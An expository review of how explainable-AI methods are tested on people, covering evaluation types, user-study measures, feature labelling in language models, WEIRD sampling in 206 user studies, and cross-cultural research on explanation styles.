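# Whose understanding counts when AI explanations are tested on people

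## What it means to test an explanation on people

Explainable AI is a research field that develops ways to tell people how an AI model works or why it produced a particular output. Modern models compute their outputs from enormous numbers of learned values, and nobody can read a reason directly from those values. Banks, hospitals and regulators still want reasons, so researchers build tools that produce simplified explanations. The quality of an explanation depends partly on whether people understand it, which researchers can test.

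In an invented example, a bank's model gives the average applicant a score of 50, the bank lends to anyone at 50 or above, and one applicant is refused with a score of 39. The refusal letter lists three factors, each with a weight showing how much it contributed to her score: share of payments made on time, −9; number of open loans, −6; length of credit history, +4. Adding the weights to the average gives her score (50 − 9 − 6 + 4 = 39). A credit analyst will probably read the list correctly. The applicant may also see that her payment record lowered her score the most. But if she concludes that closing two loans would raise her score by six points, she is inferring something the list doesn't show, because it explains only the score she got.

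In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave 54 people a chart of the weighted factors behind an AI score for a higher credit card limit. On questions that the chart could answer, such as which two factors mattered most, 67.6% of the answers were right. On questions that it could not answer, such as whether raising one factor would raise the score, people chose the right response, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 28.7% of the time. Whether these people mostly understood the chart therefore depends on whether understanding includes recognising what the chart cannot show, as well as reading what it does. They were largely lay people, as 71% of participants across the whole study reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Loan officers might have done better, though the paper cites earlier work in which data scientists also misread such charts.

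The claim that people understand an explanation is incomplete until we know which people. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) asked "explainable to whom?" and pointed out that the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger may need different explanations. The field's best-known definition, from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", without specifying which human. Some researchers, including Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, link interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why. Many others use the two words interchangeably.

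An interpretability method, in the broad sense, is any technique that produces an account of how an AI model works or why it gave an output. An explanation is the text, numbers, highlighted image or chart that the method shows a person. A human judge is a person whose rating, prediction or description researchers use as evidence that an explanation is understandable. A user study is the experiment or survey that collects this evidence. In the credit card case, SHAP (a widely used way of computing the weights) was the method, the chart was the explanation, and the 54 participants were the human judges.

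Statisticians distinguish three groups of people, which Degtiar and Rose (2021) define for medical trials in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*. The sample is the people who took part, the study population is the people whom that sample represents, and the target population is the people to whom someone wants to apply the conclusion. Xuan and colleagues had a sample of 316 across all versions of their experiment. Their study population was, roughly, members of the recruitment platform Prolific who had an approval rating of at least 95% and a desktop computer. If a bank relied on the result, the target population would be everyone whose application it scores, a much larger group that includes people who own no computer and people who would never sign up for paid surveys. Generalizing means claiming that a finding holds for such people, or for languages and settings that nobody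 tested. Samples in this field come mostly from populations that behavioural scientists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

### Explanations of a model's inside

The loan list explains a single output. Other interpretability methods try to explain the parts inside a model, and their explanations look quite different.

When a language model processes text, each piece of the text sets off a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that becomes active on certain inputs. *DECODE* (2026) gives two plain examples: a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The first plausibly stands for mathematics and the second for misspelling. (Researchers also call the input factors of a credit model "features", which is a different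 use of the word.)

The sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. It is a second network that learns to split the internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the procedure for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns the activity *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*. A decoder then reconstructs *x* approximately as x̂ = W*f* + *b*, where each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction and *b* is a constant. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty that grows with the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, and typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input.

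These methods produce directions and numbers, so researchers give each feature a label, a short description of what it responds to. Because there are many thousands of features, they have a language model write the labels, which is called automated labelling. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic does it. A language model reads passages on which the feature was active and writes a label. It then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. Some researchers treat such labels only as hypotheses. No person takes part in this process, so a high score shows only that a language model could use the label. To test whether a given reader could use it, researchers sometimes ask people to rate features.

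### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the model's explanations, and researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation works, but it is expensive because it takes up doctors' time.

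Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict what a model will do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few factors a model uses, as a stand-in for understandability and computes it.

Both shortcuts assume something about people. Tests on lay judges are informative about doctors only if the two groups respond to explanations in similar ways, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves gave a reason to doubt this. A clinician already groups autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, so she can learn more from one item in an explanation than someone without that grouping. She may also prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts she knows. Tests without people also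 depend on human judges, though less visibly. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate once human experiments had validated the formal property. A researcher who reports that a new method uses fewer factors is thus relying on the judges in some earlier experiment, including whatever was particular about them. Doshi-Velez and Kim advised matching the claim to the type of evaluation, and this extends naturally to matching it to the people tested, so that a result from crowd workers supports a claim about crowd workers.

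### What user studies measure

Stated satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect. People rate how far they agree that an explanation is, for instance, sufficiently detailed or complete. Many studies take their items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that this questionnaire still lacks psychometric validation.

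Perceived understanding is measured by asking people whether they understood. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes items researchers have used, such as "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). Other questions have a right answer, such as which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis. The difference is easy to lose when results are repeated. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model significantly improved perceived understanding, which is a finding about how well people felt they understood.

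Forward simulation tests people's understanding instead of relying on their feeling that they understand. A person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will do, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output, which is what our loan applicant would most like to know. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both to check whether people have an accurate picture of the model's logic.

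Task performance goes further and measures whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. A radiologist who can predict the model's output perfectly may still follow it when it is wrong.

These measures often give different results, even for the same people. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that participants thought a transparent explanation was more understandable than one based on Shapley values, the mathematics behind SHAP, but scored higher on the comprehension test with the Shapley-based one. In a study of 200 people, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared four types of explanation and found that people drew the most unfounded conclusions from the two types whose content they grasped most readily. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who saw the explanations'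 limits.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed American crowd workers 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It explained its answer with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, people predicted the AI's answer, and they preferred the similar meals and trusted them more. In another, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but they spotted the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

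An explanation may succeed in a study of students and fail in a study of nurses because the two groups differ, or because one study used ratings and the other used a test.

### Understandable and true are different properties

An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about the model. Researchers refer to an explanation's accuracy as correctness, faithfulness or fidelity. Human judges usually cannot assess it because they cannot see what the model did.

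Ehsan and Riedl's own work shows that people can like an explanation that doesn't accurately describe how an AI decides. They trained a network on the spoken commentary of people playing *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The network then produced similar commentary for an AI player, "as if" a human were making the moves and thinking aloud. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that this approach deliberately gives up an accurate view of the AI player's decisions. One version of the commentary could even draw on parts of the screen that the AI player did not consider. Participants generally preferred detailed commentary, which is good evidence of what people like to hear from a game-playing AI but no evidence of how it chooses its moves.

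Baer and colleagues measured how an explanation's correctness affects understanding. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each belonging to one of two classes, with a coloured band over the region that supposedly decided the AI's classification. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew the true region and could shift the band to overlap it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of overlap, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

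With fully correct explanations, the average forward simulation score was 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 62.5% at 85% overlap, but this difference was too uncertain to interpret. At the two lowest levels it fell to 54.4% and 52.5%, close to guessing. At full correctness, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the lowest level 37% still agreed, though nobody in that group got more than three quarters of the predictions right. Across all conditions, participants' ratings of their understanding correlated only weakly with their scores (0.24 at most). Even among the 23 people who predicted at least 80% correctly with fully correct explanations, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used.

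The experiment is a strong argument against relying on ratings, at least for this type of explanation. But all 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and held at least a bachelor's degree, and roughly half of those who saw perfect explanations still failed to learn much from them. The experiment doesn't show how people with less schooling would do.

### How often researchers test on people at all

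Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database for English-language papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these papers. They set 16 aside as off topic, found no human test in 109 and found some form of human study in 128. Those 128 were 54% of the 237 on-topic papers and 0.7% of all the papers in the search.

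The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search required a word like "human" or "user" shortly before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list. It would therefore have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study", as that of Baer and colleagues does. Some of the 18,254 papers also use explanations for scientific discovery, without claiming that lay readers will understand them. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which they cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated with users. The true figure is probably between 0.7% and 20%, and even at 20% most methods are published without being tested on people.

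Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many gave no information on the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the authors, so readers cannot tell who was studied or compare them with the target population. Many used college students where the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts, and some relied on two or three domain experts. Many of the tests amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether people found the method explainable.

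### How a narrow sample can pick the wrong method

Knowing that a study's participants came from a narrow group does not establish whether other people would have judged the explanation differently. A constructed example shows what has to be true for a narrow sample to mislead.

Suppose a target population has two groups, A (say, university graduates) and B (everyone else). Researchers test two interpretability methods, X and Y, on a sample that is 90% A, while the target population is only 30% A. The figures are the shares of people who understand the explanations.

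| | Group A | Group B | Sample (90% A) | Target population (30% A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 90% | 50% | 86% | 62% |
| Method Y | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| Lead of X, in points | +15 | −20 | +11.5 | −9.5 |

Each average weights the groups by their share. The average for X is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 in the sample and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 in the target population. The researchers would see a comfortable lead for X and recommend it, but the population would be better off with Y, even though nobody made a mistake in the experiment. If *p* is the share of group A, X leads by 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20, so it wins only where A makes up more than about 57% of the people.

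The ranking of X and Y depends on the mix of groups because of an interaction, a difference between groups in the size or direction of an explanation's effect. Here, switching from Y to X raises group A's score by 15 points and lowers group B's by 20. A difference only in average scores would do less harm. If group B had scored 60% with X and 45% with Y, it would have found both methods harder than group A did, but X would have led by 15 points in any mixture of the two groups. The sample would have overstated how many people understand the explanations, but the test would still have identified the better method. An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged, as when X leads by 15 points in one group and by 5 in the other.

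Medical statisticians know the problem well. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) describes a breast cancer treatment that works better at early stages. If the trial has a different mix of stages from the target population, its average effect will differ from the population's. Degtiar and Rose explain that unrepresentative subjects bias a result only if some people are more likely to enter the study than others, the effect varies between people, and the two are correlated.

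Researchers who record who took part can correct for an unrepresentative mix of groups by computing results for each group and weighting them by the groups' real shares, as in the last column of the table. But the sample must include enough people from the small group to measure the effect there. With 100 judges per method and only ten of them from group B, the 20-point advantage of Y in that group would have a standard error of about 21 points, and the researchers could not tell it from chance. If the sample contains nobody from group B, there is no result to weight. Weighting also doesn't help when the explanation itself is changed for new readers, because the statistical methods assume that everyone receives the same treatment. A translated explanation is a new text and needs its own test.

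## A review of 206 user studies and the people they sampled

Researchers can weight their results by group only if they know who took part. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed a decade of user studies to see what researchers reported about their participants and how widely they applied the results.

They sorted the samples with the label WEIRD, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined in a 2010 article on the "weirdest people in the world". According to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), 96% of samples in psychology came from WEIRD populations, which make up 12% of the world's people. Henrich and his co-authors also showed that Americans, commonly undergraduates, were frequent outliers on many psychological measures, as Linxen, Sturm and colleagues recount in *How WEIRD is CHI?* (2021). This difference matters more than the small share of humanity sampled,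 because testing American students would be enough if they responded like everyone else.

A writer on the psychology blog Replication Index objects that the label "WEIRD" makes the samples sound more diverse than they were. The label also covers France, Germany and Sweden, but the standard participant was a white, middle-class American college student.

### How Peters and Carman counted

In July 2022 Peters and Carman searched Scopus, Web of Science and the preprint server arXiv, combining 15 variants of "explainable AI" with words such as "user", "audience" and "developer". The search returned 2,523 records, of which 535 were duplicates. They excluded 1,796 of the other 1,988 based on titles and abstracts. Most of these were technical papers, for example ones that only introduced a new method (1,270), or theoretical papers and guidelines (446). Four were studies with five participants or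 fewer. That left 192 papers, and they found 14 more by following citations. All 206 papers report surveys of people about explanations of AI decisions, and 195 of them appeared between 2019 and 2022.

Both authors classified every paper independently. They recorded the participants' country or region and used it to label the sample WEIRD, non-WEIRD or mixed. They also noted whether the researchers showed awareness that culture might limit where the results hold, and classified how broad the conclusions were.

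A restricted paper limits all its conclusions to the sample or the study population. It may do this with a phrase such as "our participants", a quantity such as "some European users", or just the past tense. An unrestricted paper contains at least one claim about a whole category of people. Peters and Carman rewrote several such claims to show the difference. One paper concluded that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should", which they changed to "participants often failed to trust an AI when they should have trusted it". Another paper reported that users "understand" explanations about categories more readily than explanations about continuous quantities, and they changed only the verb, to "understood".

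Such judgements leave room for disagreement, so the authors calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa for the authors' own coding ranged from .71 to .90. Two researchers who did not know the project then classified the scope of conclusions for a quarter of the data, and their kappas with the authors were .66 and .74. Suppose, for example, that two coders each call 70% of papers unrestricted. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), and a kappa of .66 would mean that they actually agreed on about 86%. They would differ on about one paper in seven, which is respectable for a rule that can depend on the tense of a verb.

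### Who took part and whom the conclusions covered

In 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit their results. In 99 (48.1%), they did not report where their participants came from.

The other 107 papers mentioned 32 countries or regions. The US appeared in 53 papers, the UK in 13 and Germany in 12. China appeared in five and India in four, and one paper mentioned Africa without specifying a country. Of these 107 papers, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD samples.

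Peters and Carman analysed the scope of conclusions only in the 107 papers that gave information on their participants, because a paper without it might have had a diverse sample that justified a broad claim. They classed the conclusions of 75 of these papers (70.1%) as unrestricted.

| Sample | Restricted papers | Unrestricted papers | Total | Share unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 87 | 72% |
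| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| All | 32 | 75 | 107 | 70% |

In 63 papers, researchers tested only people in WEIRD countries and wrote about users, humans or non-experts in general. These make up 84% of the unrestricted papers, which is only slightly higher than the share of all 107 papers that had only WEIRD samples (81%).

The studies that made broad claims did not have more diverse samples than the rest. Mixed samples were slightly rarer among unrestricted papers (7 of 75) than among restricted ones (4 of 32), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.51). The number of countries made no clear difference either. Of the 82 papers that covered a single country or region, 56 were unrestricted (68%), against 19 of the 25 that covered several (76%). With only 11 mixed papers, the statistical tests could have missed a modest relationship. But 56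 is far more unrestricted single-country papers than there would be if researchers had carefully matched their claims to their samples.

People who review many studies are well placed to notice such a pattern. In September 2022 Peters and Carman searched the same databases for reviews of user studies and found 34. In 28 of these (82.4%) they found no indication that cultural variation might affect what people need from an explanation. Two of the other six mentioned a relevant difference, such as a preference for simple or complex explanations, without discussing it further. None of the 34 measured how common WEIRD sampling was, and 32 did not comment on it. One review warned against overgeneralizing experimental results but also made an unrestricted claim itself. In total, 28 of the 34 reviews contained unrestricted conclusions. This probably makes the problem worse, since someone who reads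 only the review doesn't see the original description of the participants.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Peters and Carman call most of these unrestricted conclusions "hasty generalizations", meaning claims broader than the evidence and justification the researchers provided. A hasty generalization can still be true, and they accept that researchers may have had good reasons to think culture irrelevant to their particular study. They object that hardly anyone wrote those reasons down. The 93.7% figure supports this objection well, because a single remark about culture anywhere in a paper should have been enough to take it out of that group.

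The 70.1% figure is weaker. The review classed a paper as unrestricted if it contained one broad sentence, even if the paper limited the same finding elsewhere. Peters and Carman defend this rule by arguing that researchers revise a manuscript several times, so they probably think any broad claim that remains is warranted. But researchers may not edit their verbs that closely, and a present-tense sentence after "our study shows that" could easily be a habit of style. The figure is best read as the share of papers with at least one broadly worded claim.

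If all 99 papers that did not report participants' origins had only WEIRD samples, the share across all 206 papers would be 90%, and if none of them did, it would be 42%. The higher end is more likely, because Linxen and colleagues found that researchers in human–computer interaction rarely mention the country when readers can assume it is the US. In addition, 60 of the 206 papers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and Peters and Carman cite research suggesting that 80% of its workers come from the US.

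Country is a rough stand-in for culture, but it was usually the only clue in the papers. Peters and Carman acknowledge that it ignores expatriates and mixed populations. Samples were labelled WEIRD by country, not by the participants' own schooling or income, so the label would cover a US sample made up entirely of recent immigrants or one of Americans who left school at 15. Some of the nine papers with only non-WEIRD samples may also have tested university students whose education closely resembled that of the usual American participants. The review is therefore much more informative about geography than about expertise or social class.

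The search excluded papers not written in English, and Peters and Carman suggest that the boom in Chinese AI research might significantly counteract the bias they found. Its 15 search terms also did not include "interpretable machine learning", a common name for the same field.

The review has no data on whether people elsewhere would have judged the explanations differently. American participants' ranking of two methods would not hold for Indian users only if the difference between the groups favored one method strongly enough to change the order. Peters and Carman predict that cultures will differ in how they respond to explanations that cite an agent's inner states and explanations that cite rules or circumstances, but none of the 206 studies tested this.

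### Counts from neighbouring fields

Peters and Carman suggest that explanation research may rely more on WEIRD participants than research on human–computer and human–robot interaction. They estimate that 73–75% of papers in those two fields had only WEIRD participants, but the comparison is less direct than it seems.

Linxen and colleagues examined all 3,269 articles from the 2016 to 2020 proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of these, 2,768 reported a study with people, and the participants' country was stated or could be inferred in 1,076 (38.9%). Those 1,076 papers contained 1,507 samples, of which 1,102 (73.1%) were Western. Because Linxen and colleagues counted each sample separately, a paper that compares Americans with Indians contributes one Western and one non-Western sample, whereas Peters and Carman would classify the paper as mixed.

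The review's list of countries contains 168 mentions of a country or region, and 141 (84%) are Western, which is still well above the figure for CHI. However, a separate table of how many countries each paper covered implies 191 mentions, so the list seems to be incomplete. If all 23 missing mentions were non-Western, the share would fall to 74%, about the same as at CHI. Explanation research probably samples Western countries more heavily than CHI research does, but the published numbers are not enough to be sure.

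The share of non-Western samples in the CHI data rose from 16.3% in 2016 to 30.2% in 2020. Convenience seems to explain much of the remaining imbalance, since in 81% of the papers at least one author worked at an institution in the participants' country. Linxen and colleagues also looked at education, which country counts don't measure. In the 667 papers that gave enough detail, about 70% of participants were at university or had finished a degree.

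Other reviews found similar proportions. In human–robot interaction, *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) lists 203 Western study locations and 69 non-Western ones, and 79.2% of the participants with a reported nationality were Western. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, *WEIRD FAccTs* reports that 84% of papers had only Western participants and 63% had only American ones.

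In *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022) looked for any explainable AI research on the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), rather than measuring what share of studies was Western. Their searches in late 2021 found 208 papers. After they removed duplicates, surveys and off-topic papers, 16 remained, mostly on India. Thirteen of the 16 applied a technical explanation method, and all thirteen used at least some local data. But only three of the 16 involved people in the work, and the researchers tried to deploy their system with its intended users in only one.

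So researchers were more willing to use data from these countries than to ask people there whether the explanations made sense. A model trained on Indian health records may predict well for Indian patients even if an Indian nurse can't follow its explanations. The small number of papers is consistent with the 20 with mixed or non-WEIRD samples in Peters and Carman, because their non-WEIRD category also includes rich countries such as Japan and South Korea.

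### Has practice changed since 2022?

More recent reviews of explanation research do not answer this directly, because they count other things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies from 100 papers, with searches that ended in January 2024. Its list of recorded characteristics includes the authors' locations but not the participants' countries. It did find that researchers often left out more basic facts. They omitted participants' ages in 61 of the 121 studies, and reported gender in only 56 and knowledge of AI in only 34. The review had no starting year, so it includes some old studies and its numbers cannot show a trend.

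*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) contains a similar complaint about expertise. Many researchers report something about their participants' knowledge, but most do not report enough to compare studies, and most rely on participants' own estimates. The authors suspect that differences in knowledge cause many of the field's inconsistent results. They recommend repeating earlier studies with different target groups, which would directly test whether the results hold for other groups.

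Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues (2026) write in *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction* that research at the main computing venues still focuses mostly on WEIRD contexts. The counts they cite date from 2015 to 2024, so these are not new evidence about 2026.

Three recent papers still use the old kind of sample, though they are too few to support conclusions about the whole field. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) recruited chess players on MTurk, about 98% of whom identified as white. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) analyses 698 responses from people who lived in the US and were fluent in English. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 native English speakers from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US rated explanations of an AI's verdicts on factual claims.

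Peters and Carman advised researchers to recruit through Prolific instead of MTurk because Prolific's members are more diverse. The US study and the 12-person study both used Prolific, but then screened out most of that diversity by country and language. A language filter is sensible when the explanations are in English, since a participant who struggles with the language may fail for reasons unrelated to the method. But the results then apply only to fluent speakers, and a better platform won't extend them to anyone else unless researchers also change whom they admit.

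Peters and Carman also suggested a remedy that needs no new participants. Researchers can include a "constraints on generality" statement that names their study population and explains why they think it is representative.

Peer review may discourage researchers from studying people in the Global South. Nigatu and colleagues held four focus groups with 16 researchers in human–computer interaction, nearly all of whom had published on the Global South. Ten had received reviews of that work that they considered biased. They described reviewers who treated their papers as development research, dismissed their theoretical contributions, and expected long explanations of why knowledge from these communities matters. The organizers invited people partly because they had received such reviews, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common these reviews are.

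Nigatu and colleagues also cite earlier work on the pressure to put the location in the title when a study takes place in the Global South. If that pressure is widespread, papers would tend to describe American participants as "users" but Kenyan participants as Kenyans. The data from Peters and Carman lean in this direction, since 72% of the papers with only WEIRD samples were unrestricted, compared with 56% of those with only non-WEIRD samples. But there were only nine non-WEIRD papers, so the gap could easily be chance.

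## Culture and the kind of explanation people prefer

Peters and Carman expected culture to matter for AI explanations because of experiments on how people in different countries explain one another's behaviour. In many of them, Americans tended to cite a person's character, while people in Asia tended to cite the circumstances. None of the experiments involved AI. Their relevance to AI explanations depends on how well the findings have held up and on how much explaining a loan decision resembles explaining why a colleague stole an idea.

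### How people explain behaviour

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared Hindus in Mysore, India, with Protestants in Chicago. Participants described two good and two bad things that people had done, and explained after each story why the person had done it. According to the Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, Americans cited the wrongdoer's personality in 45% of their explanations of bad behaviour and the context in 15%, while Indians cited personality in 15% and context in 32%.

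The participants seem to have learned these habits as they grew up. American children aged 8 to 11 cited personality in 13% of their explanations, and American 15-year-olds did so in 30%. Lavelle (2019) recounts in *The impact of culture on mindreading* that Indian adults also cited context more than Indian children did.

Miller's participants chose their own stories, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. One Indian participant described a worker who took an advance and disappeared, and blamed the worker's poverty. One American participant described a peer who took credit for the participant's ideas, and blamed the peer's selfishness. Poverty is a more likely reason for the first act than for the second, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the stories they chose.

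Miller therefore gave American students some of the Indian stories, changing details such as the currency. In one, a lawyer late for court has an accident on his motorcycle. He takes his injured passenger to hospital and leaves before hearing the diagnosis, and the passenger later dies. An American called the lawyer "obviously irresponsible". An Indian adult said that he had a duty to his client, that he might have been nervous or confused, and that the passenger might not have looked badly hurt. Both were explaining the same act, so the difference between their explanations cannot come entirely from the stories.

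In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng looked for the same contrast in newspapers. They compared American and Chinese-language reports of two mass murders in the US, one by a Chinese graduate student and the other by an Irish-American postal worker. Each man had suffered a career setback and shot his supervisor, several bystanders and the person who had handled his case. According to Lavelle, American papers described the killers' minds, with phrases such as "mentally unstable". Chinese-language papers wrote about relationships and social pressures, for example that the student "did not get along with his advisor".

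Newspaper reports may not reflect what their readers think, but Morris and Peng also showed people cartoons of fish moving in relation to one another. Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to attribute a fish's movement to something outside it.

### Analytic and holistic thinking

Nisbett and Norenzayan (2002), in *Culture and Cognition*, treat such results as part of a broader difference between two styles of thought. Analytic thinking separates an object from its surroundings, categorizes it by its attributes, and uses rules about the category to explain what it does. Holistic thinking attends to the whole scene and explains events by the relationships within it. It relies more on experience than on formal logic and is more tolerant of contradiction. Nisbett and Norenzayan consider analytic thinking more typical of Westerners and holistic thinking more typical of East Asians.

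Some of their evidence is about what people notice and remember rather than how they explain behaviour. In a 2001 experiment, Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Both groups said about as much about the large, bright fish in the foreground, but the Japanese made about 70% more statements about the surroundings. Putting an object against a new background also made the Japanese worse at recognising it, but made no difference to the Americans.

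The two styles should also affect how people group things. Someone who groups by rule puts a whale with a mouse because both are mammals, while someone who groups by resemblance may put it with a shark. In a related 1997 experiment described by Nisbett and Norenzayan, Dedre Gentner and a colleague showed people an object with an invented name, such as a cork pyramid called a "dax". They then showed them a white plastic pyramid and some pieces of cork, and asked which was the dax. More than two thirds of American four-year-olds chose the object with the same shape, but fewer than a third of Japanese four-year-olds did. The gap between adults was equally large.

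The experiment shows that the two groups extend a new word differently, which they could do even if they see the pyramid the same way. It is not enough to support Nisbett and Norenzayan's inference that Asians and Westerners "literally see different worlds". English grammar distinguishes countable things from substances much more consistently than Japanese does, so an American child may just have learned that a new noun usually names a thing with a shape.

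This difference could still matter for AI, because some explanations present similar cases and others present attributes. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants photographs of meals with either four similar meals or a list of recognized ingredients. A holistic thinker might learn more from the similar meals and an analytic thinker from the list. All the participants were American crowd workers, so the experiment cannot show whether the better format depends on culture.

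### How well the contrast holds up

In *Many Labs 2* (2018), the largest check on psychological findings across countries, Klein and colleagues repeated 28 published experiments with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Miller's comparison was not among the 28, but several experiments from cultural psychology were. In one, people decided whether an object belonged with a group that shared a single feature or with a group it resembled overall. In another, they judged whether the writer of an assigned essay believed what it said. A third, which originally compared Indians and Americans, tested whether people see everyday actions as choices.

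Klein and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 15 of the 28 findings. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the repetitions. The average person in one condition scores higher than about 73% of the people in the other when the effect is 0.60, and higher than about 56% when it is 0.15. Results differed little between samples from more and less WEIRD countries.

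That last result is a reason not to assume that any finding from American students will fail elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about AI explanations, because most of the 28 experiments tested effects that nobody had particularly expected to vary with culture. Effects close to zero everywhere also have little room to vary, and most of the 11 effects that varied between samples by more than chance would predict were among the larger ones. In addition, many participants outside the West were university students, who may be more like American students than their neighbours are.

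In 2006, researchers in Taiwan retested Morris and Peng's finding, which they suspected came from an unusual sample and murder stories that were not equivalent. They balanced the nationality of the killers and tested university students living in Taiwan, and could not reproduce the preference for situational explanations. They then asked Taiwanese people why a candidate had lost the 2000 presidential election. People who opposed him blamed his personal qualities more than his supporters did, which suggests that loyalty, as well as culture, affected their explanations.

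They also disputed the assumption that people who notice circumstances will blame them. When circumstances encourage an act, there is less need to explain it by the person's character. But if the circumstances discouraged the act, someone who notices them may conclude that only a very determined person would have gone ahead. A person who pays close attention to context may therefore blame character more.

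Other experiments found smaller or more conditional differences than the general contrast implies. In a 1998 study, Choi and Nisbett had people read an essay whose author had been told which side to take. Americans and Koreans both tended to assume the author believed what the essay argued. The groups differed only after participants had written an assigned essay themselves, which led the Koreans, but not the Americans, to recognise that the author had had no choice.

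A gap between two cultures can also be a gap in expertise. Nisbett and Norenzayan describe a study of the Itzaj Maya, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest, and students at the University of Michigan. Participants compared arguments about animals. For example, the conclusion that all birds have a trait is better supported if two very different birds share it than if two similar birds do. The students preferred the argument with more diverse examples 96% of the time. The Maya preferred it only 35% of the time, often rejecting it because they knew something about the species that made it implausible.

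The researchers then tested Americans who worked with trees. Park maintenance workers in Illinois reasoned about trees much as the Maya had reasoned about animals, relying on what they knew of the ecology. Knowledge of the subject therefore probably explained much of the apparent cultural difference between American students and Guatemalan villagers. In a study of AI explanations, a difference in knowledge could just as easily look cultural if the participants in one country knew more about lending, medicine or computers.

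### What the labels leave out

Most of the experiments that Nisbett and Norenzayan review used college students, and the great majority of the Westerners were American. The East Asians came from China, Korea or Japan, and some took part in English in the US. So the case against narrow samples in AI research relies partly on other narrow samples. These experiments provide little evidence about Nigerians or Brazilians, or about anyone without a university education.

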